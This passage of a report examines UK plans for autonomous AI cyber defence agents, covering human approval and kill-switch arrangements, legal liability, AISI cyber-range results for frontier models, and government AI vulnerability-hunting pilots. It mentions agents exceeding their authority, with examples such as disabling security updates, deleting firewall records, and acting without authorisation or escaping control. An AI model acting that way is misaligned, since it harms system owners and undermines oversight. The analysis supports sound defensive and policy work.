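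He borrowed security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. A defender has to persuade the people who rely on a system to accept changes to it, and they may have good reasons to object.

Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. He wrote that some directors would hardly care whether an attacker or a botched defence had taken down the company's IT. Marks and Spencer lost weeks of online sales after shutting down its own systems to contain a real attack. An agent that shut systems down over a false alarm could cause a similar loss.

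The contrast is slightly overdrawn, because Chismon's account of attackers fits criminals with thousands of possible targets better than the patient intruders who worry Horne. An intelligence service that has spent a year hiding in a power company's network can't risk a hundred noisy failures, because one might expose it. Chismon's account of defenders holds whichever kind of attacker they face.

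### What the NCSC already advises

In May, the NCSC and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States had given similar advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. In the text on the Australian Cyber Security Centre's website, they tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them unrestricted access to critical systems.

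Their examples show how an agent can do damage while following instructions. One told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. One that installs patches might delete the firewall's records because an employee with no authority over them asked it to. The agencies therefore recommend narrow permissions, and more independence only as an agent proves itself. They want a person to approve any high-impact action, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

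The NCSC added its own interim guidance in August, after several incidents in which AI systems took actions nobody had authorised. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, identifies the NCSC's main demands as sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls. Sandboxing means running an agent in a closed computing environment that limits what it can reach.

Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC also suggests organisations might first run agents in office hours, when more people are watching. This is sensible for most agents but awkward for a blue agent, which would be most useful at night or on a bank holiday weekend like the one when Marks and Spencer discovered its intruders.

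For defenders who want to automate something now, Chismon offered five tests of an action's risk: its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Cancelling one receptionist's stolen password is low-risk on all five, because it affects one person, the result is easy to foresee, and the IT desk can issue a new password in minutes. Updating the software on a server that several wards use is risky on most of them, even if the update is usually harmless.

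Security engineers have sorted actions this way for years. IACD's *Low Regret Automated Response* (2018), from an American project on automated cyber defence, advises against automating a response when the threat is unconfirmed and the response could badly disrupt the system. Better AI models may confirm more threats, but disrupting an important system, such as a hospital server, would still do serious harm.

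### How a good agent can be wrong most of the time

Real attacks are rare among the events a blue agent monitors, so its alerts are much less reliable than its error rate suggests. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A hospital trust's defensive agent checks 100,000 events a day, such as logins and network connections. Ten of them are malicious. The agent flags 90% of malicious events and 0.1% of harmless ones.

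- It flags 9 of the 10 malicious events.
- It also flags about 100 of the 99,990 harmless ones.
- If it blocks everything it flags, about 100 of its 109 blocks are wrongful, or roughly 11 in every 12.

The agent handles 99.9% of harmless events correctly, and the trust still has a hundred angry members of staff every day.

Now the trust requires an analyst to approve each block. A review takes ten minutes, so 109 reviews take about 18 hours, and the trust needs somebody on duty day and night. If the analyst recognises every real attack and wrongly approves only 5% of the false alarms, which is a generous assumption, the wrongful blocks fall to five a day.

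Human review delays the response. If alerts arrive at random and one analyst reviews them in turn, the average alert waits about 16 minutes before its review starts, and the block comes 26 minutes after the alert. An intruder who reached another machine every five minutes would have reached five more by then. If the analyst worked only from nine to five, an alert at six in the evening would wait 15 hours, enough time for the intruder to reach 180 machines.

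The trust could also let the agent act alone only when it is nearly certain. Under this stricter rule, the agent might catch six of the ten malicious events and wrongly block one in 100,000 harmless events. The analyst would review the other alerts.

| Rule | Wrongful blocks a day | Malicious events blocked at once | Malicious events blocked after review | Average delay for reviewed blocks | Time spent on reviews |
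|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent blocks everything it flags | 100 | 9 | 0 | – | None, but staff must undo the mistakes |
| Analyst approves every block | 5 | 0 | 9 | 26 minutes | 18 hours |
| Agent acts when nearly certain, analyst reviews the rest | 6 | 6 | 3 | 22 minutes | 17 hours |

The mixed rule looks best here. It immediately stops two-thirds of the detected attacks and causes one extra wrongful block a day, though it saves the analyst very little work.

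Whether one wrongful block is acceptable depends on what the agent blocks. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is right, *D* the extra harm an intruder would do while the alert waited for review, and *W* the harm from a wrongful block. Assuming the analyst makes no mistakes, the agent should act at once if *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*. In this example, *D* has to be more than 11 times *W* for an ordinary alert, but only more than a sixth of *W* for a nearly certain one. An ordinary alert could easily justify disconnecting a receptionist's laptop, but even a nearly certain one might not justify disconnecting the server that holds the scans.

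An analyst who rejected all 109 alerts unread would still be right 92% of the time, and a tired one may drift towards doing that. Another might approve everything because the agent's alerts are confidently worded. In either case, the review would delay the trust's response and add little judgement.

### Four levels of autonomy

An agent can report what it finds, recommend a change, make the change once a person approves, or make the change and report it afterwards. Official plans and advice refer to all four levels of autonomy but are much clearer about the lower ones.

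The Independent's *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system* (2026) described agents that would "detect and flag" threats, which is the lowest level of autonomy. By July the NCSC wanted agents that could eventually make significant changes in real time.

| Level | Examples in official plans and advice | Main open question |
|---|---|---|
| Report | National scanning; summaries of threat intelligence for analysts | How staff will keep up with the findings |
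| Recommend | Government pilots, in which people reviewed the flaws AI found | When an agent has earned the right to do more |
| Act with approval | System resets and deletion of critical records, in the May guidance | Who approves at night, or when the action affects several organisations |
| Act and report | Real-time changes to live systems and automated blocking of known malicious domains, in the July design | Which changes qualify, and what error rate is acceptable |

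The top level covers two quite different arrangements. In its August guidance, the NCSC distinguishes a human "on the loop", who watches an agent and can step in, from a human "out of the loop", who reviews nothing. If an agent accurately reports a change, an engineer who sees the report within seconds and can reverse the change is on the loop, but one who reads it the next morning is effectively out of the loop.

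In the July design, the NCSC wants agents to make important changes to critical infrastructure, but the May guidance, which it co-wrote, advises using them only for low-risk tasks. Most likely, the design describes what the NCSC hopes to achieve eventually, while the guidance covers what organisations should do now. The May guidance bases its advice on the current immaturity of security practices and standards, and Chismon called safe autonomous defence an unsolved problem that needs research.

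But press accounts of the design include no test for moving from one level to the next, and an agent's owner, a government body and a regulator might each think the decision is theirs. As Stan pointed out, the Treasury also did not explain in October how far the tools it is paying for will act without human oversight. That month Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, called for "machines that leave us, human beings, in charge", a description a minister could apply to every level in the table.

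### Whose computer is it?

The hospital trust can authorise an agent to test and change the trust's own machines, but it cannot authorise any action on someone else's. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a program or data on a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, and a person can commit that offence through recklessness, without intending harm.

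The CyberUp Campaign (2023), which lobbies to change the law, complains that the Computer Misuse Act prohibits all unauthorised access "irrespective of intent or motive". It argues that defenders often need to interact with victims' and criminals' computers when the owners have not given permission and may never give it.

National scanning is usually lawful, because anyone who puts a login page on the internet invites ordinary requests. Using a flaw to confirm that a stranger's server is vulnerable, or closing the page from outside, would need the owner's consent or some other legal authority. The July design avoids much of this problem because each organisation controls the agents on its own network. Internet providers can also block a malicious domain without touching the infected machines.

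Suppliers are harder to deal with. Some of a hospital's records may be on a software company's servers, and a red agent that followed a connection from the hospital to the company could exceed its owner's authority within seconds. The worry is a practical one because, according to Martin, AI models made by four large American companies, including Google and OpenAI, got into real systems last summer during security tests.

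Parliament wrote the Act for people, and an agent cannot be guilty of a crime, so a court would have to ask what the person running it knew. If nobody expected the agent to leave the hospital's network, prosecutors might struggle to prove a section 1 offence, but they might still argue under section 3 that running it with such loose limits was reckless.

CyberUp wants a statutory defence, which would let a person accused under the Act argue in court that the work was legitimate. It proposed four principles for judging such a case in the CyberUp Campaign's *Protecting legitimate cyber security activity*, and Computer Weekly summarised the current version in April:

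- **Harm and benefit.** The benefits of the act must outweigh the potential harm.
- **Proportionality.** The person must take all reasonable steps to minimise the risks.
- **Intent.** The person must act honestly and sincerely, with the aim of improving security.
- **Competence.** The person's qualifications and professional memberships should support the claim to know what they are doing.

A court could assess harm, benefit and proportionality for an agent by examining its limits and the records of what it did. The intent would have to be the operator's. Competence is harder to apply, because one well-qualified tester could start fifty agents and leave them unattended. It would make more sense to ask whether the operator had tested the agents and could stop them.

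Reform of the Computer Misuse Act has moved slowly. In a February committee debate on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the Conservative Ben Spencer proposed requiring ministers to review the need for a legal defence within 12 months of the bill becoming law, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026). In May the government said it would reform the Act through a new National Security Bill, according to *Computer Misuse Act reform is finally on the bill*, a blog post by Steelwise, a small consultancy, which expected the bill to include a defence for good-faith security work. Such a defence could save a researcher from a conviction, but it would not give Cyber Shield general permission to repair strangers' computers.

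### Who pays for the damage

Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) notes in its summary of the May guidance that a person remains accountable for what an agent does. This does not determine who pays for any damage the agent causes.

If a council's agent sent out a mistaken warning and the hospital trust's agent disconnected a server because of it, a patient harmed as a result would probably sue the trust. The trust might blame the council, the firm that built the agent, the lab that supplied the model, or the NCSC if it had passed the warning on. That guidance warns that when several agents contribute to a decision, scattered records and opaque reasoning can make it hard to tell which one caused an error.

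Contracts can settle some of this liability in advance. But software suppliers usually cap what they will pay, and the trust has no contract with the council. A cautious hospital lawyer would let agents recommend changes but not make them. Unclear liability could therefore hold back Cyber Shield even if the agents worked well.

The government's proposed regulatory sandbox might help. In such a scheme, firms try new products under a regulator's supervision, often with clearer or looser rules for a limited time. (It is unrelated to the closed computing environments in the August guidance.) According to Stan, the government will "scope" a sandbox for agentic security tools across critical infrastructure, the public sector and industry, which means working out what it would cover. Hospitals therefore cannot join one yet.

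A useful sandbox would produce public figures on how often agents wrongly blocked something and how long people took to reverse it, because hospitals and insurers can't assess a risk that nobody has measured. It could also test standard contracts for sharing liability. A regulator could not waive the Computer Misuse Act, so trials would need the consent of everyone whose systems an agent might touch, unless Parliament changed the law.

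### If waiting for approval means losing

Supporters of more autonomy can answer that a person who takes 26 minutes to approve a block is too late to stop an attack that takes ten. In July the NCSC warned that attackers could "move at machine speed and greater scale", as The Record reported, and this was its main reason for proposing Cyber Shield.

The hospital example supports them more than it first seems to, because it described a quiet day. During a large attack, 1,000 of the 100,000 events might be malicious. With the same error rates, the agent would correctly flag 900 of them and wrongly flag 99 harmless ones, so about nine in ten blocks would be right. Reviewing all 999 alerts would take one person about 166 hours, or nearly a week of working around the clock. Compulsory approval would therefore become unworkable when the agent's blocks were most likely to be right.

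The trust could plan for this by agreeing that the agent may act more freely once a senior engineer declares an emergency. That takes one human decision instead of 999. The trust should not let the agent declare the emergency itself, since an intruder might want to provoke one.

Time limits would help too. A blue agent could block a suspicious connection for 15 minutes and call an analyst, and the block would lapse unless the analyst extended it. A mistaken block would then last only 15 minutes, which the accounts office could put up with but an intensive care unit might not. Time limits only suit actions that people can easily reverse, such as blocking a connection, because a deleted record may be impossible to restore.

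The speed argument therefore justifies letting agents take a limited set of quick, reversible actions that their owners have agreed to in advance. It is a much weaker reason to let them rewrite the settings of a power station. Chismon would probably accept the quick, reversible actions, since reversibility is one of his tests, but he also warned organisations not to wait "for agentic defence to roll in and protect them". The balance of risks may already be changing. In the summary of its post of 1 December, the NCSC wrote that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". That progress makes delay more harmful, but it doesn't make a wrongful block any less harmful.

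### When an agent causes the incident

On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced that the NCSC and AISI were working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It warned that a major incident could "play out quicker and wider" than the emergencies governments normally plan for. Ministers also want ways to identify and report near misses, and a week later they tabled an amendment on learning from AI cyber incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

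The announcement was mostly about hostile agents and agents that escape human control. But a national network of defensive agents could cause a serious incident without any attacker if many of them acted on the same false warning. Near-miss reports would be particularly valuable for preventing this. If an analyst at one trust stopped an agent from disconnecting the wrong server, every other trust using that agent would want to know the same day. Staff may keep quiet if they expect blame, so the rules will have to make reporting safe. The Cabinet Office has left the details to discussions with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to implement the rules.

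The NCSC's August guidance says an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" in an emergency and halt its agents immediately. This may mean stopping the program and also cutting the agent off from the network and the model it runs on.

Switching off a defensive agent does not reverse the changes it has already made, and it removes a defence from the network, possibly in the middle of an attack. A hospital trust would therefore need a record of every change, a tested way to undo it, and enough staff who still know how to defend the network by hand. If the trust had cut its security team because the agents were doing well, it might be unable to switch them off safely.

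## How far AI has strengthened attackers

The case for letting defensive agents act quickly depends on how dangerous AI has made attackers. In laboratory tests, the best models at first got halfway through an attack on a weakly defended network. Within a year, the best models took over a much better protected network in every completed run. Real attacks have changed much less. The NCSC reported a clear rise in AI-assisted attacks only from September 2026, and the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses.

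### Serious incidents rose, then fell

The NCSC calls an incident nationally significant if it falls in the upper categories of its severity scale. It counted 89 such incidents in the year to August 2024 and 204 in the following year, according to *UK*, an Infosecurity Magazine article on the 2025 Annual Review. The total fell to 80 the year after that, according to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026).

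| Year to 31 August | Reports received | Incidents needing NCSC support | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | – | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

Reports rose by 6% in the latest year, while nationally significant incidents fell by 61%. The year with 80 such incidents probably includes the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, which stopped production from 1 September 2025 and counts as one incident regardless of its cost.

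The fall is hard to reconcile with what Horne told the Glasgow conference in April. The Record reported him as saying that the NCSC was handling four nationally significant incidents a week and that the rate had been fairly steady since October. At that rate, the NCSC would have handled about 130 between the start of September and his speech, well over the 80 later counted for the whole year. The NCSC may have changed how it grades or groups incidents, or Horne may have been using a different count. Until the agency explains the difference, the fall is weak evidence that attacks became less serious.

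None of these totals separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't. Often nobody could tell, because a fraudulent email written by a model looks much like one written by a fluent criminal. The timing doesn't support the government's case either. The jump to 204 came before any model could complete AISI's simulated network attacks, so it can't have been caused by AI agents carrying out whole attacks, though criminals may have used AI for smaller tasks. The fall to 80 came while models were improving very quickly, but that count ended on 31 August, just before the NCSC began to see more AI-assisted attacks.

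In the Annual Review, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with phishing, the misuse of valid accounts, or the exploitation of public-facing applications or remote services, Constantin reports. All four methods are much older than today's AI models. AI may have made them faster or cheaper, but these counts don't measure any such change.

### Sixteen steps out of 32

AISI measures attacking ability more directly, by building simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, for AI agents to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network with weak defences. The agent has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

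The early results are now out of date, but they show how fast the models improved. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released early in 2026, completed an average of 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

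An attacker who gets stuck at step 16, halfway through, may have stolen some passwords or files but doesn't control the network. The more important change came in April, when Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps.

A newer version of Mythos finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts when AISI tested it in May (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts in each test, the rise from three to six could be luck. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

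The Cooling Tower simulation matters more to a water company because it focuses on operational technology. The April version of Mythos failed because it got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI could not tell how well it would have handled the industrial part. The May result removed some of that doubt, though a simulation leaves out much of what an intruder would meet at a real waterworks.

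AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving, using the length of the tasks they can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At the time it was unclear whether this was a single jump or a new trend.

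The ranges were easier to attack than real networks because nobody was defending them and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded in April that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos

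Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, fifteen days before Jarvis spoke. The model's system card, in which the company describes its tests and the risks they revealed, has a chapter on cyber security. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, Anthropic thought the model dangerous enough to justify Project Glasswing, an initiative worth more than $100 million to "secure the world's most critical software".

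Computer Weekly's account of Jarvis's speech described the thousands of flaws that Mythos had found as "previously known", which would make the achievement much smaller. A tool that rediscovers known flaws can still help an attacker find unpatched computers, but it doesn't give the attacker flaws that are new to the software's maker.

In the official text of the speech, Jarvis referred to zero-days, which are previously unknown flaws. His example of a flaw that experts had missed for two decades also makes sense only if they didn't already know about it. CPO Magazine likewise describes the flaws found by this generation of models as "previously unrecognized". Computer Weekly probably meant "previously unknown". The total of "thousands" is harder for outsiders to check, because responsible researchers keep a flaw secret until the software's maker has had a chance to fix it.

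Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. According to Epoch AI, they argued that no catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Mythos on a range of cyber tests. This is a fair reason to doubt that Mythos was uniquely dangerous, but a weaker reason to doubt that either model could attack a network, since a public model has filters against misuse and criminals need time to learn how to use it.

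AISI's tests support much of what Anthropic claimed. Besides the ranges, AISI sets models shorter puzzles in which they must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and Mythos succeeded 73% of the time. AISI called Mythos a step up in a field that was already moving quickly. But the tests used puzzles and weakly defended networks, so they could not show how Mythos would do against a well-defended company.

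### Zero Energy

AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, to test that. It represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the American security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review its defences. The network has separate areas for general business, management and research. It encrypts or signs internal traffic, reserves a workstation for administrators and runs software that looks for malicious activity on its machines.

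The agent starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and has to gain administrative control of the research area. There is no set number of steps. AISI planted a route through its earlier ranges but not this one, so the models had to find a way in that the designers had not intended.

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Says AI Has Taken a Step Change in Offensive Cyber Capability* (2026) reports that the range took five months to build. Models solved it the first time AISI used it.

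| Result published | Model | Range | Outcome | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 16 of 32 steps on average; never finished | – | – |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | – | – |
| May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Finished 6 of 10 attempts | – | – |
| May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | – | – |
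| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Never finished | – | – |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A fault in the test equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The newer model took about a third as long and cost about two-fifths as much. Its fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

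Suppose a hospital trust's only analyst works from nine to five. If an agent that matched GPT-6.2 Astra's median time began an attack at five in the evening, it would finish at about 8.25 the next morning, before the analyst came back. A trust with someone on duty all night would have many hours to notice the attack.

AISI also reported that the models did original security research, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. They formed ideas about how a defence worked, tested them and built their own tools. This is a bigger change than the success rate alone suggests, because an agent that only follows known methods should fail once an organisation has blocked them.

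The test still made several things easier for the attacker:

- Nobody watched the network or responded to the attack. The protective software ran automatically, but there was no security team, human or AI.
- A fault in the router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.
- AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the most recent security updates.
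- OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results.

The router fault probably matters most to the claim that the models can break into a hardened company from outside, because it meant they didn't have to get past the outer machines first, as AISI had intended. The result is better evidence of what a model can do once an intruder has some access, the stage at which the NCSC says defenders have their advantage.

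Cyber Shield is supposed to supply the defenders missing from the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) tests. In April, AISI said it would build test ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. The Zero Energy range has stronger defences but no real-time response, so it can't show whether a defensive AI agent would have stopped the attack.

Other differences could favour an attacker in the real world. The simulated company was small, with no cloud services, no staff to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that real organisations have. Better software around the model, a bigger budget or human guidance might also have improved its results. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to KBY Technologies. It hasn't yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, although it expects to.

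The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet Cyber Essentials or the Cyber Assessment Framework, but that such attacks would probably be detectable. It said the results were not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation".

The NCSC also expects open models, which run without a company's filters, to reach similar ability during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that they are four to six months behind the best models. If that is right, the safeguards on OpenAI's models give defenders a few months to prepare. The NCSC has told organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours and warned them that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

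### What attackers have actually done

For a long time, the evidence from real attacks was much more modest. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its cyber misuse rules between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for their "orchestration", roughly how well they organised AI to carry out a larger operation, rather than for their technical skill.

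That finding is worrying because organising agents may be easier to learn than hacking. But a banned account does not necessarily mean an attack succeeded, and the study covers only one company's customers and ends before Anthropic announced Mythos.

*AI Security 2026* (2026), by the security company Sophos, reached a similar view based on the company's work for more than 625,000 customers. It found that AI was helping both attackers and defenders do familiar things faster, while evidence of entirely new kinds of attack was "limited rather than absent". Sophos's caution is more convincing because the company sells protection against these attacks and so has some reason to exaggerate them.

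In July, the NCSC had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack, but it warned that frontier AI could shift the balance in favour of attackers, Futurescot reported.

By November, the NCSC had published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), in which Chismon and two colleagues described what had changed since September. Organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks by people using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that directs AI agents to break into systems, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Developers originally made this software for red teams. It does much the same job as Cyber Shield's red agents, but the attackers use it without the system owner's permission.

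Artex was the tool the NCSC saw most. Attackers reportedly used it in an October incident that compromised the European Commission, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The attackers relied on cheap open models or on illegal resellers of access to commercial ones, so the filters on the best public models had not stopped them.

The NCSC found that these frameworks are faster and search more thoroughly than people working without them. They learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run on many targets. But "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and the frameworks gave attackers no ability they could not have obtained elsewhere. The frameworks also generate a lot of activity that defenders can spot, although future versions may be stealthier.

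This fits quite well with the NCSC's earlier assessment of the threat up to 2027, in which it judged it highly likely that AI tools would give more states and other groups the ability to break into systems. In the autumn, it saw this kind of spread, with ordinary attackers becoming faster and more persistent.

The NCSC did not quantify the "marked rise". Three weeks earlier, when Horne launched the Annual Review, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both statements can be true because the earlier one compared attacks with the number of new flaws, while the later one described attackers using AI to find old weaknesses that organisations had left open. A forgotten password key or an unprotected connection between programs does not appear in any list of newly discovered flaws.

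### "Within two years"

The NCSC headlined its November warning "UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". According to Constantin, the NCSC's more specific forecast in the Annual Review is that attackers are highly likely to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. The NCSC also thinks China, Russia and other states are highly likely to use AI routinely in cyber operations by then.

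Britain and the EU blamed Russia's FSB security service for a failed attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have cut off power to 500,000 people. Horne also pointed to the recent hacking of refrigeration systems in French supermarkets, according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). Neither account says the attackers used AI.

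The forecast is therefore less dramatic than the headline suggests, because criminals would only have to add AI to a kind of attack they already carry out. Whether the forecast comes true will also be hard to judge, because people will disagree about whether ransomware counts as AI-powered malware if a gang used a model to write only one part of it. According to ABC News, the review predicts that AI will do more to enhance and scale existing methods than to find new vulnerabilities.

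### PHP2Shell

Two flaws in PHP, together called PHP2Shell, came to light in October and complicate that expectation. They could let an outsider take control of a web server without a password. About 70% of the world's websites use PHP, though not all of them were necessarily open to attack. The makers of PHP released emergency updates on 21 October, and website owners around the world had to install them in a hurry (Kerner, 2026, *PHP2Shell explained*).

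Accounts differ on how AI was involved in the PHP2Shell flaws. OpenAI said frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Researchers also told reporters that AI had helped to uncover the weakness (CBS News, 2026, *What to know about the PHP bug*). Researchers at the security firm Wiz, who helped to disclose the flaws, stressed that AI had made it much easier to turn a bug about ten years old into a working attack (Cross, 2026, *Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities*).

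These accounts are compatible, since researchers could have used AI both to find the flaws and to prove that they were dangerous. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the more flattering account. The safest description is that researchers found the flaws with AI's help and also used AI to help build a test attack.

Many websites went offline, mostly because their owners took them down. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that government agencies and media organisations were among those responding, and that the widespread downtime did not mean hackers had got in. Cross reports that the Dutch counterpart of the NCSC took its own site offline as a precaution. The disruption at Marks and Spencer also came partly from a defensive shutdown, but the website owners acted before they had any sign of an intruder.

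Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026) reported that attackers had since begun to use the flaws. If OpenAI is right that researchers found them before attackers did, PHP2Shell is an example of AI giving defenders a head start, though this does little for anyone who hasn't installed the update.

The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had already told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", The Record reported. In November, according to Martin, Horne said that the project behind Linux, the operating system on many of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. The fixes show that defenders were working faster too.

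### Jarvis's claims, eight months later

Jarvis accurately described what Anthropic had reported about Mythos. AISI's tests showed that the model was a large advance but did not confirm the number of flaws. By the end of the year, Mythos no longer represented the most that AI could do. In April it took over a weakly defended network in three out of ten attempts. By December OpenAI's models had beaten a much harder network in every attempt, and a typical run cost a few hundred dollars or less.

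He also said that AI was already automating attacks. The accounts Anthropic banned suggest this was true of parts of attacks, but in April there was little public evidence of AI carrying out whole attacks on British organisations. His claim was closer to the truth by autumn, though the NCSC's November post describes people using AI agents, not a fully autonomous system choosing its own targets.

Jarvis's warning that AI was finding flaws faster than people could patch them was partly a forecast. The makers of major software have since fixed flaws at a remarkable rate. The warning is much more accurate for the organisations that have to install those fixes, many of which can't follow the NCSC's advice to patch within hours.

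Jarvis's "machine-speed threat" exists, but so far it mostly consists of cheap, persistent attacks on neglected systems. According to the NCSC's post, good ordinary security could prevent nearly everything it had seen by late November. Those attacks support spending on basic security more than building a national network of agents. The laboratory results make a stronger case for Cyber Shield because they suggest what attackers will be able to run on their own computers in 2027, four years before the unconfirmed date for the finished system.

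## What AI defence has achieved so far

Government teams have used frontier AI to find hundreds of flaws in their own code very cheaply. Nearly all the published results are about finding weaknesses, which is the job of Cyber Shield's red agents. Far fewer are about repairing flaws, and almost none are about catching intruders.

### Nine organisations and £13,000

The government described its first pilot in *When AI leaves the lab*, a case study it published on 12 June. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT, ran weekly hackathons for a month. Staff from nine government organisations met in person and used AI to look for flaws, with help from AISI and NCSC specialists.

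They searched only public code repositories, which store a program's code and the record of changes to it online. Departments publish much of their code so that others can reuse it. The pilot was easy to arrange because teams could send this public code to an AI company with little extra review. But people had already checked the code before publication, and the pilot didn't cover the closed and ageing systems that worry the National Audit Office.

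The organisers let each team build its own tools. One team passed every repository through six AI agents, each challenging the previous agent's work. In one case, an agent downgraded a flaw after finding that a backup mechanism was in place. A member of the team then checked every line. Another team ran ordinary scanners first, then had AI follow up the results and try to combine small weaknesses into a route for an attack. A third department wrote five sets of reusable instructions, called Skills, for Anthropic's Claude models, so that anyone could repeat the audit across hundreds of services.

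The Skills suggest that at least one department used Claude, but the case study doesn't name the models behind the results. According to the case study, many models at or near the frontier scan code about equally well if people break the task down properly. If that is right, a British defence may not need the labs' newest model to scan code.

The teams produced 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. That excludes the time of the people who built the tools and checked the results, which probably cost far more. Departments already knew about some of the weaknesses and had guarded against them in another way. The government has not said how many of the 407 findings were real, how many were new or how long the repairs took. It did say that departments had fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws. *UK Government Finds 400+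 Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the government had patched hundreds of flaws, which is more than the case study claims.

One of the critical flaws was in the code for an important government digital service. The service's developers used GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss proposed changes, and had set it to run some tasks automatically. One task started when somebody posted a comment in a particular format. It copied text from the comment into a command and ran that command, so a stranger could have run their own commands by putting them in a comment. They might then have stolen the passwords that the task used and altered the service's code. GitHub has protections against proposals from unknown contributors, but they didn't apply here because a comment started the task.

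This flaw is serious, and it is a good example of what AI can add. The text became dangerous only after passing through several steps, so a tool that examined each step separately might have missed it.

### What the figure of 1,352 counts

A second pilot covered more departments. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said the two pilots had used AI "to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities" in 548 repositories belonging to 18 departments. That is about two and a half vulnerabilities per repository. If the total includes all 407 findings from the first pilot, the second produced 945.

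A Cabinet Office press release the same day rounded the total to "over 1,000". It first says the pilots "identified and addressed" these vulnerabilities, but later calls them "potential" ones. Its supporting link leads to the June case study, which covers only the first pilot. The government doesn't appear to have published a similar account of the second.

"Addressed" is also ambiguous. It could mean that somebody fixed the flaw, or that somebody decided an existing protection was enough, which is reasonable but leaves the vulnerability in place.

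The severity of the flaws is even less clear. Chapman (2026), in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*, reports that the government has published no breakdown by severity or department. It has confirmed that departments fixed all the critical flaws, but not how many there were.

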